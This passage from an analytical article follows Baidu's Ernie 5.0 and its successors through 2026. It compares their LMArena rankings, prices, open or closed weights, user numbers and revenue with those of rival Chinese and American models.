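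ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reports that Dola Seed 2.0, which belongs to the family of models behind the Doubao chatbot, was sixth on the text ranking on 16 February. Ernie could hardly have been higher than tenth. It therefore lost first place among Chinese models no later than 16 February, and most likely on the 15th, when Arena listed ByteDance's model. That is 32 days after ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined the ranking, or 28 if GLM-5 was ahead from its first day.

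Baidu as a company had led its Chinese competitors for longer, probably for about eight weeks. Its Preview-1203 model entered the LMArena ranking on 22 December with 1,451 points, more than any other Chinese company's model had in mid-January.

By March, Ernie ranked fifth among the Chinese models, but the gaps were small. It trailed Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Max by 12 points, which means that users would prefer Qwen's answer about 51.7% of the time. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points. Ernie trailed GLM-5 by 3 points and Kimi by 1 point, gaps much too small to rank the three models. Ernie's score had fallen 8 points since January, and the rest of the change in its rank came from rivals that were slightly better or about as good.

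Alibaba Cloud wrote that Qwen3.5 Max ranked sixth in the world and first in China on the version of the ranking that does not adjust for length and formatting. It ranked 14th on the default version, which does. Voters evidently liked the way Qwen laid out its answers, and a company can quote whichever version ranks its model higher.

The best Chinese models showed no sign of catching up with the American leaders between January and March 2026. On 16 January, Gemini 3 Pro led Ernie by 31 points. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola Seed 2.0 by 39 points, according to CryptoRank (2026), citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Both gaps have margins of error, so the difference between them may not be real.

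The 39-point lead means that users prefer Claude's answer about 55.6% of the time. CryptoRank also described the lead as "only 2.7%", but this percentage is meaningless because Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes.

### Price, coding and agent work

Four Chinese models were within 3 points of each other in March, which makes it easy to compare them on other things. The last column prices the example used earlier for Ernie, a contract of 20,000 tokens that the model turns into a summary of 2,000:

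| Model | Score in March | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Contract summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1,455 | Open (MIT licence) | $1.00 / $3.20 | 2.6 cents |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1,453 | Open (modified MIT) | $0.60 / $3.00 | 1.8 cents |
| Ernie 5.0 | 1,452 | Closed | $0.85 / $3.40 | 2.4 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,452 | Open (Apache 2.0) | $0.39 / $2.34 | 1.2 cents |

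Ernie's price was similar to the others. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the whole ranking, would have cost 15 cents for the same job. The real differences may be larger or smaller than the table shows, because companies usually charge for reasoning tokens, and some models use many more of them than others.

The main difference is that customers could download the other three models but not Ernie 5.0. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and its published files take up about 1.5 terabytes, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026), so the weights alone would fill 19 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, more than most companies will ever buy. But these companies can choose among several hosting firms and switch if one raises its prices or withdraws the model, whereas with Ernie 5.0 they depended on Baidu.

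The competitors' strongest results were in coding. GLM-5 was the best open model on Arena's code ranking in March, placing eighth overall with 1,445 points, according to CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026). It also solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in published software. Baidu's technical report has no score for Ernie 5.0 on that test. Its programming results cover only contest problems and short exercises. These are a poor substitute because most of the difficulty in fixing a bug is finding it among thousands of lines of someone else's code. The two models scored almost the same on general science questions, with 86.0% for GLM-5 and 86.4% for Ernie 5.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

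Artificial Analysis tests agent work with GDPval-AA, in which a model uses a command line and a web browser to produce office work such as a presentation or an analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 1,309, behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and well ahead of GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. So a week after the Shanghai launch, another Chinese company had an open model that did better than Google's at realistic office tasks. Two weeks later, GLM-5 scored much higher than GLM-4.7 on the same test.

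ByteDance competed on mathematics, one of Ernie's weaker subjects. The Decoder reported that ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, and failed only the sixth problem, which every other model had also failed. ByteDance also claimed gold-level results in all five university programming contests it tried. Baidu published no olympiad score for Ernie 5.0, but Ernie came last of five models on HMMT and would be unlikely to match Seed's score.

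It is hard to say how Ernie 5.0 itself would have done as a coding or office agent. Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no version of Ernie on its coding ranking or on the agent ranking it launched in June. The agent ranking uses signs such as whether people download the files a model makes and how often they have to correct it. The missing scores don't mean Ernie would have done badly, but a business that wanted a coding model in March could find results for GLM-5 or Kimi in several places, while for Ernie it had mostly Baidu's own tests. I think that business would have been right to choose GLM-5 or Kimi.

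### The case for keeping Ernie 5.0 closed

Robin Li had earlier argued that a closed model makes money, and the argument had some force for a model of this size. Very few customers could run 2.4 trillion parameters on their own machines, so an open Ernie 5.0 would probably have mainly benefited other cloud companies, such as Alibaba. They could have hosted it and sold access more cheaply than Baidu because they would not have had to pay for pre-training.

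The three Chinese companies with the highest LMArena entries in January (Baidu), mid-February and March all kept those models' weights closed. Alibaba did more than anyone to make open Chinese models popular, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba's top models have had closed weights since late 2025. Dola Seed 2.0 was also closed. All three companies have other large businesses to protect, unlike Moonshot and Zhipu, for which publishing a model is an inexpensive way to become known.

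The opposing argument starts from the same prices. If customers will pay more for a closed model only when it is better than the open ones, Baidu could charge extra for Ernie 5.0 for about a month. By March, two open models had caught up with it in LMArena votes and were better documented for the work that businesses pay most for. If a company took three months to test and approve Ernie 5.0, the model would have fallen from first to fifth among Chinese models in that time.

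Secrecy also made Ernie harder to trust. Outsiders could not check its size, repeat Baidu's tests on the same files, or run the experiments on routing and elastic training that the technical report leaves out. Engineers who can't inspect how a model works have less reason to write about it, build tools for it or teach it to students. Li had this kind of attention in mind when he said in February 2025 that openness helps adoption.

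Whether Baidu should have made Ernie open depends mostly on how it makes its money. Giving the model away would reduce sales if customers come to Qianfan for Ernie, but would advertise Baidu's services if they come to rent computing power and would accept any good model. Baidu's 2026 results give some support to the second possibility.

### Users, share price and revenue

Baidu's assistant is almost certainly not twice as popular as Doubao, although news reports put its monthly users at 200 million and Doubao's at 101 million.

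Caixin Global (2026) cites a different figure for Doubao, 155 million *weekly* users in early December 2025, from the research firm QuestMobile. Weekly users are also monthly users, so by the same definition Doubao's total for December must have been at least 155 million, and was probably a good deal higher. The 101 million must therefore be an older number or a count of something else, such as daily users. Caixin's figure comes from a timeline labeled as AI-generated, so it could be wrong, but it fits better with what is known about Doubao, which had overtaken Ernie Bot by 2024.

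The 200 million has its own problem. A user of a separate chatbot app has to install it and open it. If the count includes everyone who came across the assistant in Baidu's main app while searching for something, Baidu needed fewer than a third of that app's 679 million monthly users to reach 200 million. Whether that is a lot of use depends on how often they came back. Suppose, for example, that 200 million people use one assistant twice a month, and 155 million use another three times a week:

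200 million × 2 = 400 million uses a month

155 million × 3 × 4.3 ≈ 2 billion uses a month

The second assistant would get five times as much use with fewer users.

Neither number is a very good guide to Ernie 5.0. People had to pick the preview from a menu in Ernie Bot, and Baidu also offers DeepSeek's R1 in its search engine, so many of the 200 million may never have received an answer from Ernie 5.0. Popularity depends on habit, marketing and which app is already on the phone. The 200 million figure does show that Baidu can get a model to a great many people, which most of its rivals can't.

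The stock market responded more quickly, with Baidu's shares rising by nearly 10% in Hong Kong at the time of the January launch. That is a large move for a company of Baidu's size. But investors were buying a share of the whole company, including its AI chips and robotaxis, and most of them could test the model only on the website, as anyone could. They had also known about the preview since November and about the LMArena ranking for a week. The rise is evidence of what investors expected Baidu to earn, whether or not they were right about Ernie.

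Revenue is better evidence that customers pay for something. In the second quarter of 2026, Baidu had revenue of 31.3 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026). The average quarter of 2025 brought in:

129.1 / 4 ≈ 32.3 billion yuan

So total revenue was about 3% lower than that, at 31.3 billion yuan. AI-related businesses made up more than half of it, as they had in the first quarter. That is at least 15.7 billion yuan, compared with an average of 10 billion a quarter in 2025 for the businesses Baidu counted as AI-powered. If Baidu used the same definition in both years, its AI revenue grew by more than half while its other revenue shrank. If it reclassified some products as AI-related, the growth was smaller.

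The most striking growth was in GPU cloud, the business of renting out accelerators, where revenue rose 283% from a year earlier. Customers can run any model on these accelerators, including DeepSeek, Qwen or their own. They may have chosen Baidu because of Ernie, or equally because it had chips available when chips were scarce, so this revenue could have grown quickly even if Ernie were mediocre.

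The results do not list revenue for Ernie 5.0 separately. Monthly counts of the tokens that paying customers processed with Ernie 5.0 and with the other models on Qianfan would help show how its paid use compares with theirs.

### Ernie 5.1 and the promised return

Baidu regained the lead among Chinese models on 29 April, when Arena added a preview of Ernie 5.1, the smaller model extracted from Ernie 5.0, to its text ranking. The preview entered at 13th overall, while Ernie 5.0 had been 28th three weeks earlier.

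This lead was even shorter. On 18 May, SuanNi reported in *Qwen 3.7 Debuts* that Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max preview was 13th and the only Chinese model in the top 15. Ernie 5.1 had therefore dropped out of the top 15 in under three weeks. The drop may have taken only 15 days, since Arena's changelog shows that Qwen3.7 Max was added on 14 May.

Ernie 5.0's month looks better in this company. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) has GLM-5.1 in 14th place on 8 April, just ahead of Qwen3.5 Max in 15th and ByteDance's newer Dola Seed 2.0 Pro in 18th. With the earlier changes, that gives roughly this order of leaders:

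| First among Chinese models | Joined | Days until the next leader joined |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 (0110) | 14 January | 32 |
| Dola Seed 2.0 preview | 15 February | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 Max preview | 19 March | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 22 |
| Ernie 5.1 preview | 29 April | 15 |
| Qwen3.7 Max preview | 14 May | – |

The table is approximate because it uses the dates when models joined. Another model, such as Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, could have led for a few days in late April. Some of the changes were also too small to mean much. In March, for example, Qwen3.5 Max was 2 points ahead of Dola Seed 2.0, with a margin of error of about 11.

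No company held first place among Chinese models for much more than a month. Losing it by mid-February was normal for a Chinese model in 2026 and doesn't suggest that the January votes were wrong. The label "China's best model" applied for only a few weeks, so a company quoting it in April was citing an outdated ranking. Baidu held first place twice in these four months, which no other company clearly did before Alibaba in May.

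Baidu's managers seem to have been dissatisfied with this record. On the second-quarter earnings call in August, they said that Ernie would return to the top tier of the industry, which amounts to an admission that it had fallen behind by then. TechNode, which reported the statement, described the return as a target that Baidu had yet to reach. The managers also said on the call that they aimed to complete a primary listing in Hong Kong by the end of the year, and a company preparing for a listing has good reason to sound confident about its products.

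The meaning of "top tier" is less clear. If it means the top ten on LMArena, Ernie 5.0 had reached it in January. If it means matching the best American models across coding, agent work and reasoning, Ernie was never top tier, since Gemini 3 Pro beat it on most of Baidu's own tests.

### Ernie 5.5 Flash

Baidu began releasing its next model on 5 November with the base model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. It opened the first post-trained version, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, to paying customers on Qianfan on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It published that version's weights on 24 November.

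The licence is Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive in common use. It lets a company run the model, change it and sell products built on it, as long as the company keeps the copyright notices. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) notes that the base model has separate terms, so a firm that wants to post-train the base model itself has to read a different licence.

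Ernie 5.5 Flash is a much smaller model than Ernie 5.0:

| | Ernie 5.0 | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 280 billion |
| Active parameters per token | under 72 billion | 14 billion |
| Active share | under 3% | 5% |
| 80-gigabyte accelerators for the weights, at one byte each | 30 | 4 |
| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Weights | Closed | Open (Apache 2.0) |

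Four accelerators fit in one ordinary server, so a hospital could run this model in its own building. It could also give the model about 750,000 words at once, enough for a very long set of patient records. However, long inputs take a lot of extra memory, and a model may not use all of the text well.

Baidu aimed the additional training at coding, agent workflows and knowledge work, where its competitors were strongest in the spring. In one demonstration, the model wrote scripts for the design program FreeCAD that turned pictures of a building into an editable 3D model. In another, it used Blender, a 3D animation program, to lay out scenes and camera movements, and then a separate video model rendered the final footage.

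In the second demonstration, the language model plans the scene and operates the software, and a specialized system does the rendering. A year earlier, Baidu had instead promoted Ernie 5.0 as a single model that could produce the video itself. The new approach may well give better films, because a user can move a camera or a wall in Blender but can't easily do so inside a neural network.

The release also settles part of the argument about openness, at least for smaller models. Baidu now takes roughly the same approach as Alibaba, publishing models that a mid-sized company can run and keeping its flagship closed. That seems a sensible compromise, because the open model attracts developers, some of whom will later pay Baidu to host a larger one.

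There was little outside evidence on the quality of Ernie 5.5 Flash in the first weeks after its release. No Chinese model, including Ernie 5.5 Flash and Ernie 5.1, was among the top 15 text models in LMArena's ranking of 22 November. The 15th model had 1,493 points and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481, so the best Chinese model scored between the two, 34 to 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Dola Seed 2.0 had been about as far behind in March. LMArena recommended the Xiaomi model for everyday use, saying it was nearly as good as the leaders at a tenth of the price.

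Ernie 5.0 was 94th of 427 models in that ranking. Most of its fall from eighth place came from the many new models that companies had released in ten months. GLM-4.7, which had been second to Ernie among Chinese models in January, was still behind it at 104th. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th.

A few older models had overtaken Ernie 5.0, however. GPT-5.1 (High), which had been level with Ernie in January, was 79th, and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 76th and 81st. In May, Arena began counting votes with harder prompts, which may have suited these models better. Baidu's December preview, version 1203, was 89th, five places above the official release.
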